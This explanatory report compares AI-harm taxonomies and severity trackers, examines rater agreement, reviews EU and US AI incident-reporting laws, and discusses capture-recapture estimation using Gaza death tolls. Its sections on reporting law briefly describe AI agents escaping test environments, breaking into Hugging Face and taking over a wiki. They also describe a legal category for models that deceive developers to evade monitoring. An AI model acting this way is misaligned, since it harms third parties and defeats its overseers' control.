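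The 2023 framework had no scale for how severe a harm was or how many people it affected. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add both. The framework's most visible use today is in the MIT tracker, whose developers added their own severity scale.

### Who suffered which harm

The AIAAIC-based taxonomy gives more attention to the people harmed. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository and sorts the harms into nine main categories and 69 subcategories. More than 25 volunteers took part in the project. Members of the group tested drafts by classifying repository entries separately, then discussed and rewrote the definitions where their answers differed.

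Abercrombie and colleagues admit that separating direct from indirect impacts, or primary from secondary and tertiary ones, is harder than it looks. Their categories describe the kind of harm someone suffered, so an annotator can apply them without determining how the harm came about. This makes annotation easier and probably more consistent, but a direct financial loss and one at the end of a long chain of events can receive the same label.

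The taxonomy's advantage is clearest in later work with the AIAAIC data. *AI Harmonics* (2025) uses records in which human experts have noted both the type of harm and the group affected. An annotator could enter the Dutch mother's financial loss under one group and her son's separation from his family under another. The record would then list the son's harm as his own, instead of as a ticked box beside his mother's debt. As in CSET's framework, it would not show the order of events.

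### Thirty scores for every incident

Only the MIT tracker has a separate place for indirect harm. The tracker uses a language model to score each incident in the AI Incident Database, based on the attached reports, on ten types of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT started from CSET's taxonomy and added measurable criteria for the scores.

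In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed a copy of the data from 10 June 2026, which contains 1,498 incidents. Each incident has three scores for each of ten types of harm, for a total of 44,940 scores. The *direct* score covers harm directly associated with the incident, the *indirect* score covers secondary harm, and the *inferred* score covers harm that the model infers from the available information.

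Under the model, the Dutch scandal could receive a direct score for financial harm and an indirect one for civil rights. This is an improvement, because a researcher could find the case by searching for high indirect scores. But the scores apply to the incident as a whole. The harmed groups are listed in a separate field, and Giudici and colleagues note that no group has its own severity rating. The researcher would learn that the scandal had serious indirect effects but would have to read the reports to learn that they fell on children. None of the ten types is specifically for psychological harm, so the boy's distress has no obvious place.

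The scores also cannot be added up the way deaths can. The scale is *ordinal*, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. If the scores were added, five incidents with negligible harm would have the same total as one catastrophe.

Giudici and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure called AIH, which uses only the order of the scores. It rises as more incidents move towards the top of the scale. If every incident scored 1, the AIH would be 0.25. Their results for four of the ten types of harm were:

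| Type of harm | Direct | Indirect | Inferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.276 | 0.368 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.276 | 0.300 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.261 | 0.277 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The indirect figure was lower than the direct one for eight of the ten types and higher only for democracy. One explanation is that the indirect effects of AI incidents are usually mild. Another is that journalists write about an incident soon after it happens, before most indirect effects have appeared, and the model can score only what they report. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the difference, though the scores alone cannot prove it.

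The inferred scores need the most caution. For financial harm they are well above the direct scores, which means the model often infers larger losses than the reports state. Those inferences may be correct, but a casualty recorder would not count a presumed death in the same column as a confirmed one. Combining the three scores, or taking the highest, hides the difference between inferred and reported harm.

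### The schemes side by side

The comparison below uses the OECD's 2025 reporting framework because it incorporates the 2024 definitions. "Population at risk" means everyone exposed to an AI system, whether or not it harmed them.

| | OECD framework | CSET framework | AIAAIC-based taxonomy | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | An event, circumstance or series of events | A harm to a person, group or thing | A type of harm within a repository entry | An incident in the AI Incident Database |
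| Causal link | Six possible roles for the AI system | A clear chain, and no harm without the system's behaviour | Harm from the use or misuse of a technology | Who or what was responsible, and whether it was intentional |
| Field for indirect harm | No; "indirect" describes the system's role | Not in the core framework | No; categories describe the kind of harm | Yes, with its own severity score |
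| Number of people affected | Optional | Planned for a later version | Names groups | Yes, separate from the severity scores |
| Grade of verification | No, but supporting material is compulsory | No, but separates actual from possible harm | No | A confidence field and notes on missing information |
| Rule for later revision | Plans to let people add to existing reports | Not in the core framework | Covers the categories, not the records | Plans to reclassify all reports with a newer model |
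| Population at risk | No; breadth of deployment comes closest | No | No | No |

The confidence field in the MIT data is a useful start, but it isn't equivalent to the grades that Airwars gives to reports of civilian deaths. Airwars' researchers look for further sources, while the MIT model uses only the reports already in the AI Incident Database, so it can flag a report as vague but can't identify it as false.

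The last row is a problem for anyone who wants to compare the risk of two systems. Suppose two fraud-detection programs each wrongly accuse 500 people. One checks 10,000 people and the other checks five million, so their rates of wrongful accusation are 5% and 0.01%. Under the OECD's framework, a reporter could describe the first as a "narrow deployment" in one city and the second as a "broad deployment" across a country. Readers could infer from those labels that the second program checks more people, but they couldn't calculate the difference in rates.

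Combining the best parts of the schemes would preserve most of what happened to the Dutch family. An editor would enter two harms, each with the group affected, the number of people and the strength of the evidence, and a note that the second harm followed from the first:

| Harm | Group | People | Followed from | Link to the AI system |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| A. Wrongful debt | Parents | 1 | – | Established |
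| B. Placement in foster care | Children | 1 | A | Established |

Researchers could then count direct harms alone, or add the indirect harms and say so. For the whole scandal, the editor could replace each count of one with a minimum and maximum. This would take little extra work for a well-documented case. For most incidents the second row would stay empty, but it would still be more informative than a missing field, because it would show that an editor had considered indirect harm.

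### How far raters agree

More fields help only if different people would fill them in similarly. The best available test of the MIT tracker is its June 2026 pilot, which used two reviewers and ten incidents. Before the pilot, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the developers had relied on spot checks and had not completed a systematic study.

The reviewers' low score for agreement on severity, 0.31, was a weighted *kappa*. The simpler version of kappa compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

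kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The weighted version also treats a disagreement between 1 and 4 as worse than one between 2 and 3.

Reviewers can agree on most ratings and still have a low kappa. Suppose that two people rate the same 100 items and each finds more than negligible harm in ten, but they have only four of those ten in common. They agree on 88 items, including 84 that both rated "negligible". They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Of the 16 items where at least one person found more than negligible harm, they agree on only four.

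Many of the tracker's scores are similarly lopsided. In the data that Giudici and colleagues used, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents scored 1 ("negligible") for direct financial harm and only ten scored 5. A rater can match most of these scores by choosing 1 most of the time, so agreement on the remaining incidents matters most.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative chose ten incidents, one from each of seven areas of risk and a second from each of the three most common areas. The reviewers had to rely on the reports alone. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus, which served as the answer key for eight language models.

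The models did well on severity, but when they first assigned each incident to a risk level under the European Union's AI Act, four of the eight agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. After the developers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 did at least as well as the human reviewers on all five classification tasks. This result may overstate the model's performance, because the developers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which they tested them. They plan to hold back some incidents for future checks.

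The pilot also provides little evidence about indirect harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports 100 severity ratings, ten for each incident, but the published data have 30 scores for each incident. Because the ratings are of severity, the 0.31 does not measure how well people agree on whether a harm is direct, indirect or inferred. Agreement on that could well be lower, because a rater has to judge how the harm came about as well as how severe it was.

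It doesn't help much either if a model always gives the same answer. Opus 4.6 repeated its own rating 94% of the time on average, and the least consistent model did so 69% of the time. A consistent model makes trends easier to compare from year to year, but it can make the same mistake every time.

People seem to agree more when the question is narrower. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a test on injuries involving autonomous vehicles and harms involving AI chatbots. For the vehicle injuries, average kappa was 0.56 between pairs of human raters, and kappa was 0.69 between the language model and the humans. For chatbots, kappa between the model and the humans was 0.81, though one pair agreed perfectly, possibly because the rater had seen the labels. The test had few raters and ran one model only once. It also used a different form of kappa from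 MIT's, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

"Did the vehicle injure anyone?" is easier to answer consistently than "How severe was the indirect civil-rights harm?" Taxonomy developers could break the second question into smaller ones. They might first ask whether any report describes someone losing income, housing or medical care because of the incident. If so, they could ask whether a report describes further harm resulting from that loss. An annotator could answer both questions by pointing to a sentence in a report.

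Some disagreement would remain, because the facts are often missing. Paeth and colleagues concluded from their work on the AI Incident Database that uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm is unavoidable. When the only detail in a report is that "many families suffered", careful people can reasonably choose different scores. An "unknown" option would record that uncertainty better than a forced choice between 2 and 3.

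### One environmental score above negligible

MIT's *Harm Severity* reports that only one incident has a score above 1 for direct environmental damage. There are good reasons to doubt that this reflects how much AI actually harms the environment.

Counts of indirect harm depend partly on which reports the model is given to classify. Of the 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 data, 567 fell mainly under malicious actors and only 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harms, which also include job losses. The AI Incident Database's editors look for events, such as a chemical spill. Data centres' steady use of electricity and water generally isn't an event, so under the editors' rules it would often be recorded as an issue rather than an incident, or left out of the database. Abercrombie and colleagues, however, mention the strain that data centres place on local energy and water supplies among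 the harms that prompted their work.

Incident records also miss a large harm when it is split among many small causes. Suppose that AI systems answer a trillion requests in a year, and that supplying the electricity adds ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, or ten grams per request. Nobody would record a single request as an incident, and anyone who did would rightly score its environmental harm as negligible, so the records would not show the ten million tonnes.

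The requirement for a causal link has a similar effect. Under Hoffmann and Frase's framework, the AI system's own functioning must lead to the harm. Being part of a larger system that caused the harm is not enough. If generators at a data centre running a chatbot pollute a neighbourhood, the pollution comes from the generators, not from the chatbot's output. An annotator could reasonably decide that the case doesn't qualify, or that the damage is indirect.

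The indirect scores do not capture such cases. Environmental harm had the lowest AIH of all ten types on the direct, indirect and inferred scores, and all three figures were almost exactly what they would be if every incident scored 1. A field for indirect harm is of little use when the reports contain no information about that harm.

News coverage also limits which harms are recorded. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that media attention shifts between them over time. Since slow harms seldom make news, even a database that accepted every article could have few about them.

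Readers could also be misled in the opposite direction, into thinking that the environmental harm is severe. Giudici and colleagues rank environmental harm first of the ten types on two measures of *concentration*, which show how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels. It ranks first because nearly all its incidents are concentrated at "negligible". Under their formula for one of these measures, the relative distance-Gini, a type of harm for which every incident scored 1 on all three pathways would get 0.4619, and environmental harm got 0.4612. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not mean greater severity or more people affected.

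The lack of sudden environmental disasters in the tracker is fair evidence that those with a publicly known AI cause have been rare. If an AI system had opened the wrong valve at a chemical plant and poisoned a river, journalists would probably have covered it, and somebody would probably have submitted the story. The lack of cases is weaker evidence about accidents in which a company did not disclose the AI system's role. It is almost no evidence about the gradual use of power and water, because the tracker's score would be much the same if data centres had used twice as much of either.

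To test how much of the gap comes from the sources, a researcher could collect 50 well-documented cases of environmental damage linked to AI from pollution permits, court records and water companies' accounts, then look for each one in the tracker. Missing cases would point to a problem with the database's sources or inclusion rules, while cases that were included but scored 1 would point to the model or the severity scale. The June 2026 pilot cannot separate these explanations because only one of its ten incidents came from the risk area that includes environmental harm.

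## What the law requires companies to report

The European Union and California now require some companies to report certain AI harms to the authorities, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2027. These reports could fill gaps in databases built from news articles if the legal definitions cover indirect harm and researchers can see the reports.

### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

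The EU's AI Act has the broadest definition. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
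- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to cases such as a patient dying because dispatch software sent the ambulance from the wrong station. But the harm must still be on the list, which does not include a loss of public trust or a rise of a few cents in the price of petrol.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and held a consultation on them until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

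According to Hunton, another law firm, the draft says that an incident or malfunction may include a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or a period of downtime. A system can therefore cause a serious incident without failing completely. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, gives an example of indirect causation in which an AI system analyses a patient's data incorrectly, a doctor relies on the result and the patient is injured. The injury counts even though the doctor made the final decision.

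The AI Act would often not require a report of that injury. If the software is itself a medical device, the Act limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Medical-device law has its own system for reporting injuries, so a researcher who collected only AI Act reports would miss many patients harmed by diagnostic software.

### Deadlines, and a duty that arrived before its definitions

Article 73 of the Act places the reporting duty on *providers* of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies or public bodies that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. High-risk uses include hiring and deciding who receives public benefits. The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident occurred.

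A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also has a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Type of serious incident | Final deadline |
|---|---:|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
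| Death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

A *widespread infringement* is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The provider can meet any of these deadlines with an incomplete report and send a complete one later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

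The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules that define high-risk systems, and the requirements for those systems, now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus left the reporting duty at its original date of 2 August 2026.

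Providers of high-risk systems already have a duty to report, although the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as in force for AI in many regulated products. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system until the classification rules take effect. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a low number of reports will be weak evidence that there have been few serious incidents.

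The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A provider generally reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority if it builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). These reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

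The July 2025 version of a voluntary code of practice gives companies between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm, from when they learn that their model was involved. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that companies that sign the code must also consider near misses when they assess risks, although they do not have to report them. The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure companies that avoid reporting for fear of being sued.

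Several incidents in 2026 showed that the threshold is unclear. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say the definition arguably did not cover the attack, because it caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. But Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it. OpenAI reported the attack, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

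OpenAI also filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis doubts that the event met the definition. However, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed nothing formal about a security incident known as "RubyGems". The number of reports therefore depends partly on how a company reads the definition and how cautious it wants to be. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

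### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws cover far less. California's SB 53 is in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three apply to *frontier developers*, which build the most advanced models, and require them to report "critical safety incidents".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three laws define this term identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

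According to Fischer and Presta, a developer in California has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. They add that none of the recent cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments has clearly met the definition.

### A child in foster care

The earlier example of the Dutch mother and her son shows how these laws would handle delayed harm. Suppose the benefits office uses a contractor's fraud-detection program, which runs on a general-purpose model from a Californian frontier developer. The program flags the mother because of her ethnicity in 2028, and her son goes into foster care in 2030.

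Under Article 73, the contractor would probably have to report the discrimination as a breach of fundamental rights. It would have up to 15 days from when it or the benefits office became aware of it. If an auditor found the discrimination in 2028, the contractor would report it then, two years before the boy's removal. The article does not expressly require the contractor to update a complete report when further harm follows. The removal might count as a new serious incident, but only if somebody connected it to the program.

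If nobody discovered the discrimination until a lawsuit in 2031, the reporting period would start then, and the contractor could report both harms at once, which would make the record more complete than if the discrimination had been discovered sooner.

The model's developer might also have to report the case to the AI Office under Article 55, but it would first have to learn of it from the contractor, the benefits office or the press. It could argue that the fault lay in the contractor's program, not the model. None of the American laws would require a report, because there was no physical injury, no billion-dollar loss and no deception of the developer.

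### Five hundred rejected applicants

Diffuse harm is harder for the laws to catch because it may go unnoticed. In the earlier hiring example, software rejected 30% of women and 25% of equally qualified men, so about 500 of the 10,000 women lost a chance of a job. Suppose the women had applied to 500 employers, 20 to each, and all the employers had used the same program, again built on a frontier model. On average, each employer would have rejected six women instead of five.

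The EU definition can cover this. Standard Intelligence lists recruitment systems that systematically discriminate against a significant number of applicants as an example of a serious incident. The program's provider would have to report within 15 days of learning of the discrimination, or within two days if it amounted to a widespread infringement.

But no employer could tell one extra rejection from chance. The provider might be the only one with data from all 500, and if it never compared the results for men and women, the reporting period might never begin. Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and the Commission must issue guidance and a template for their monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. If the template includes rejection rates by sex, providers will be much more likely to find this kind of harm.

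The model's developer would have to report under Article 55 only if it learned of the discrimination and its model had contributed to it. The three state laws would again require no report. If the provider did report, it could cover the whole pattern in one document, so the number of reports would be as poor a measure of how many women were harmed as the number of incidents is.

Setting petrol prices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the provider of the fuel-pricing software would have no duty to report under Article 73, however much drivers had overpaid in total.

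### Who gets to see the reports

National authorities in the EU must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident reported to them. The Commission could therefore keep a fairly complete count of reported incidents, including ones that no newspaper had covered. However, Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the purposes that the draft guidance gives for the reporting duty. The list includes early warning and holding providers accountable, but not measuring the total amount of harm.

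The wiki case shows how little the public may learn. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but Hennis notes that it did not disclose when it received the report or which legal provision the report came under. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had met the requirement to report "without undue delay".

SB 53, as enacted in 2025, exempts incident reports from California's public-records law but requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Even officials may learn little from these reports, since Arnold and Llerena say existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Some states also restrict how far their agencies can share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI.

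Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report might describe a security flaw that criminals could use, and companies may be more candid if competitors cannot read what they file. But a government could protect both interests and still publish the number of incidents, the types of harm and the number of people affected. Casualty recorders similarly keep witnesses' names confidential while publishing the number of dead.

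### Should companies report events or totals?

The main argument for tying the reporting duty to an event is that a regulator can enforce such a duty. If a patient died on 3 March and the provider knew by 5 March, the regulator can fairly easily show that a report on 1 April was late. It would have much more difficulty proving that a company had failed to report its contribution to a gradual loss of trust.

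Experience in other industries supports this concern. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, pesticides and healthcare. It describes how car manufacturers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents to hand over, for example by denying that defects existed. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the faults it had disputed.

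Even a precise rule can leave a loophole. Some states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite research finding that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. They also warn that a very low reporting threshold could flood a regulator with reports of little use. A duty to report any contribution to any social harm would be vague and would set a low threshold.

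Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only mass deaths or enormous losses, governments will learn little they did not already know. The legal tests can also be circular. A regulator may need a detailed report to judge whether a model deceived its developer, but the developer has to report only if the deception occurred. Diffuse harm poses a more basic problem, because each rejection or overcharge is too small to trigger a report and the combined harm does not happen on a particular date.

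Periodic reports would avoid much of this difficulty. Arnold and Llerena recommend them for companies' unreleased models, and suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their data. The same approach would suit hiring, credit and benefits software. Each January, a provider might report how many people its system assessed, how many it rejected, the rejection rates for men and women, and how many decisions were overturned on appeal. A regulator could enforce a fixed date and list of figures at least as easily as a duty to report "serious" incidents.

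These figures would also give researchers the population at risk, which incident databases lack. The hiring program's provider would have to report the 30% and 25% rejection rates whether or not it believed anything had gone wrong. A regulator could use the rates to decide what to investigate, though the rates alone would not prove discrimination.

EU law already requires very large online platforms to regularly assess the risks they pose to society. Under the Omnibus, examinations of AI built into these platforms start from those assessments and the related audits. The law thus partly acknowledges that event reports do not suit every harm, but a company's description of a risk cannot replace a count of the people harmed.

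A company filing periodic reports could choose flattering statistics or avoid collecting awkward ones. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less if a duty depends on its own risk assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them. The cost of reporting could also be hard to justify for a small firm whose software makes a few hundred decisions a year. A sensible rule would require totals only from providers whose systems make many consequential decisions, and keep event reports for deaths and other severe harm.

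Neither kind of report would necessarily reveal what happened to the boy in foster care. His social worker would know about the removal, the benefits office about the debt, and the contractor about the program, but perhaps nobody would know about all three. Wei and Heim describe how American pesticide reporting gathers similarly scattered information from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies. A longer version of the paper (Wei and Heim, 2025) adds an aviation example, in which one central system supplies most reports of aircraft hitting wildlife but at least ten others contribute.

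Some of those reporters would have to be volunteers, but voluntary systems do not always attract them. A confidential system for American pilots and other aviation staff has received more than two million reports since 1975, but when the railway regulator set up a similar one, only 23 of about 800 companies took part.

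## Estimating harms that no database recorded

When several organisations keep incomplete lists of the same harms, some cases will appear on more than one list. Statisticians can use that overlap to estimate how many cases appear on none. The method's name, *capture–recapture*, comes from ecology. An ecologist who wants to know how many fish live in a lake might catch 200, mark them and put them back. If 60 of the next 150 fish she catches (40%) have marks, the 200 marked fish are probably about 40% of all the fish in the lake, which makes about 500 in total.

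The same reasoning works for incidents. Suppose tracker A has 200 AI incidents for a particular year, tracker B has 150, and 60 are on both lists. The estimated total, N, is

N = (size of A × size of B) ÷ overlap = (200 × 150) ÷ 60 = 500

The trackers have 290 different incidents between them, which is 200 plus 150 minus the 60 they share. By this estimate, there were another 210 incidents that neither tracker recorded.

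### When the estimate goes wrong

The formula works if researchers correctly match incidents across the two lists, both lists draw on the same fixed set of incidents, the lists are independent, and every incident has the same chance of being listed. Any of these assumptions could easily fail for AI incidents.

Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. If researchers fail to match 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the trackers gave them different titles, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 750. If they wrongly match separate incidents, the estimate falls.

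The second assumption is a *closed population*. Just as fish must not enter or leave the lake between the two catches, both trackers must cover the same period, places and kinds of harm. Suppose 50 of tracker B's 150 incidents happened in countries that tracker A ignores. Those 50 could never match an incident in tracker A, so a researcher should remove them before calculating. The estimate for the countries that both trackers cover is then (200 × 100) ÷ 60, or about 333.

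Two lists are independent if being on one makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and tracker A recorded 200 of them, or a fifth. If the lists were independent, tracker A would also have about a fifth of tracker B's 150 incidents, which is 30. But the editors of both trackers read the same newspapers, which doubles the overlap to 60. Because 60 is two-fifths of 150, a researcher would take tracker A's 200 incidents to be two-fifths of the total and estimate 500, half the true figure. The researcher could not detect the error from these two lists alone, because independent lists of the same sizes drawn from 500 incidents would have about the same overlap.

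Unequal chances have a similar effect, even if the editors never read the same article. Imagine that the 1,000 incidents consist of 200 prominent ones, such as fatal car crashes, and 800 obscure ones, such as wrongly refused benefits. Each tracker independently finds half of the prominent incidents and 5% of the obscure ones:

| | On A | On B | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
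| Prominent | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Obscure | 40 | 40 | 2 | 800 | 800 |
| All together | 140 | 140 | 52 | 377 | 1,000 |

Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer, while a single estimate misses more than 600 incidents. However, the estimate of 800 obscure incidents depends on just two shared incidents. If chance had produced only one, the estimate would have been 1,600.

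### What a third list adds

A third list can show whether the first two depend on each other. Suppose a researcher takes 100 incidents from court files unrelated to news coverage. Tracker A has 20 of them, and tracker B has 15. If the trackers were independent, about 3 of the 100 would be on both (a fifth of 15), but the researcher finds 6. The trackers therefore share about twice as many incidents as they would by chance.

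The researcher can correct for this by merging the trackers into one list of 290 incidents, 29 of which are also in the court files. The estimate is then (290 × 100) ÷ 29, or 1,000, which is correct.

Real lists are rarely this tidy, so researchers usually fit statistical models. With three lists, researchers can count the incidents in seven combinations, such as on A only, on A and B, or on all three. They have to estimate the eighth, the incidents on no list. Some models assume all the lists are independent, while others allow particular pairs to overlap more or less than they would by chance. Researchers compare how well the models fit the seven counts.

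Even a model that allows every pair of lists to be linked relies on an untestable assumption. In the example, the researcher has to assume that the trackers are as strongly linked for incidents outside the court files as for those inside. The incidents outside include all those on no list, so the researcher can't measure the link there. More lists would let the researcher test more kinds of dependence, but they wouldn't show the incidents that every list missed.

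### Deaths in Gaza

In 2025 the epidemiologist Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues used capture–recapture in a *Lancet* study to estimate deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. The health ministry's count in the first months of the war depended entirely on bodies that reached hospitals, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, while reports suggested that many of the dead were still under rubble.

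The study used three lists. The first named the bodies that staff had identified in hospitals and morgues. The second came from an online survey in which the health ministry asked Palestinians to report relatives' deaths, and the third came from obituaries on social media. Jamaluddine told AFP, in a story published by The Journal, that the researchers kept only people confirmed dead by relatives, morgues or hospitals. The use of social media extended earlier work in which Airwars had compared victims' names from open sources with the official lists, according to its *Civilian Casualties*.

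UN Women's *Invisible No More* (2025) describes how the researchers next removed duplicates, matched people across the lists and filled in missing details statistically. They then tried several models and compared how well each fitted the data.

The estimate was 64,260 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. Middle East Eye reports that the official figure was 37,877, which is 41% lower.

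The main criticism is that the lists may not be independent. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, point out that two of the three came from the health ministry. They also note that several models were plausible, and that their confidence intervals ran from 47,457 to 88,332. That range is much wider than the published interval and better shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of model.

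The ministry's role could bias the estimate in either direction. Families in contact with the ministry may have been more likely both to take a body to a hospital and to fill in the survey, which would make the estimate too low. But a family whose relative was already on the hospital list had less reason to fill in the survey, which would make the estimate too high. Some victims may have had almost no chance of being on any list. If a bomb killed a whole household and buried the bodies, there might be nobody left to fill in the survey or write an obituary.

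Spagat and colleagues checked the official figures by a different method, a survey of 2,000 households, and found that the ministry's count up to early January 2025 was about 35% too low, close to the 41% from the lists. This is good evidence that the official count was too low. However, British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* describes published correspondence that questions how representative the survey's sample was and how much results varied between interviewers.

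Middle East Eye reports another estimate, by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, of 78,318 deaths up to the end of 2024. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains the institute's method, which divides the number of reported deaths by the share of deaths that get reported. The researchers based that share partly on earlier research, including the *Lancet* study. If 41% of deaths go unreported, the 45,541 reported deaths in their data imply a total of about 77,000. The two results are bound to be similar, so they should not count as independent findings.

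Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues' approach is useful when the reporting rate is uncertain, because they use a range of plausible rates instead of a single one. A researcher who thought that AI trackers had found between 10% and 60% of incidents could estimate from 290 recorded incidents that about 480 to 2,900 had occurred. That range is wide, but a single figure of 500 would overstate how precisely the researcher knows the total.

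The *Lancet* study also covers only deaths from injury, so the overlap between its lists gives no information about the number of indirect deaths.

### Measuring the overlap between AI trackers

No published study appears to have used capture–recapture to estimate the number of AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites a paper on the method but uses the databases only to set a minimum level of harm. The calculation also requires a count of how many incidents the main trackers share, and no one appears to have published one.

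*Whose Risks Count?* comes closest. It pools three trackers into 9,001 separate incidents, with 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository and the other 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. OECD records that matched an incident in either of the other two were merged into that incident, so the totals do not show how many of the 2,872 were also in the monitor. The researchers have released their data, so someone may be able to work this out.

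*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analyses 9,705 records from the same three trackers without removing the overlap between them, and acknowledges that one incident can account for several records.

The missing count of shared incidents greatly affects the estimate. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that on 5 May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database had 657. The formula would give a total of about 1,200 if they shared 500 incidents, but nearly 4,000 if they shared 150.

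Researchers have measured this kind of overlap for lists of AI systems that governments use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compares national inventories with an international one called PSTW. Its percentages imply the list sizes below, and the last column applies the capture–recapture formula to them:

| Country | National inventory | PSTW | On both | Different systems listed | Estimated total |
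|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 196 | 242 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 183 | 565 |

If the estimates are right, the two lists together contain about 80% of Norway's systems but only a third of France's. France may have hundreds of unlisted systems. Alternatively, the French inventory and PSTW may cover different kinds of system, which would explain the small overlap and make the estimate of 565 too high. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the same problem would arise with AI incidents.

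### What would go wrong with AI trackers

Some differences in what the trackers accept would make an estimate too high. AIAAIC accepts controversies that the AI Incident Database's editors would reject, while the database accepts near misses that the OECD treats as hazards. A researcher would have to remove every record that the other tracker could not have accepted, probably by rereading the reports.

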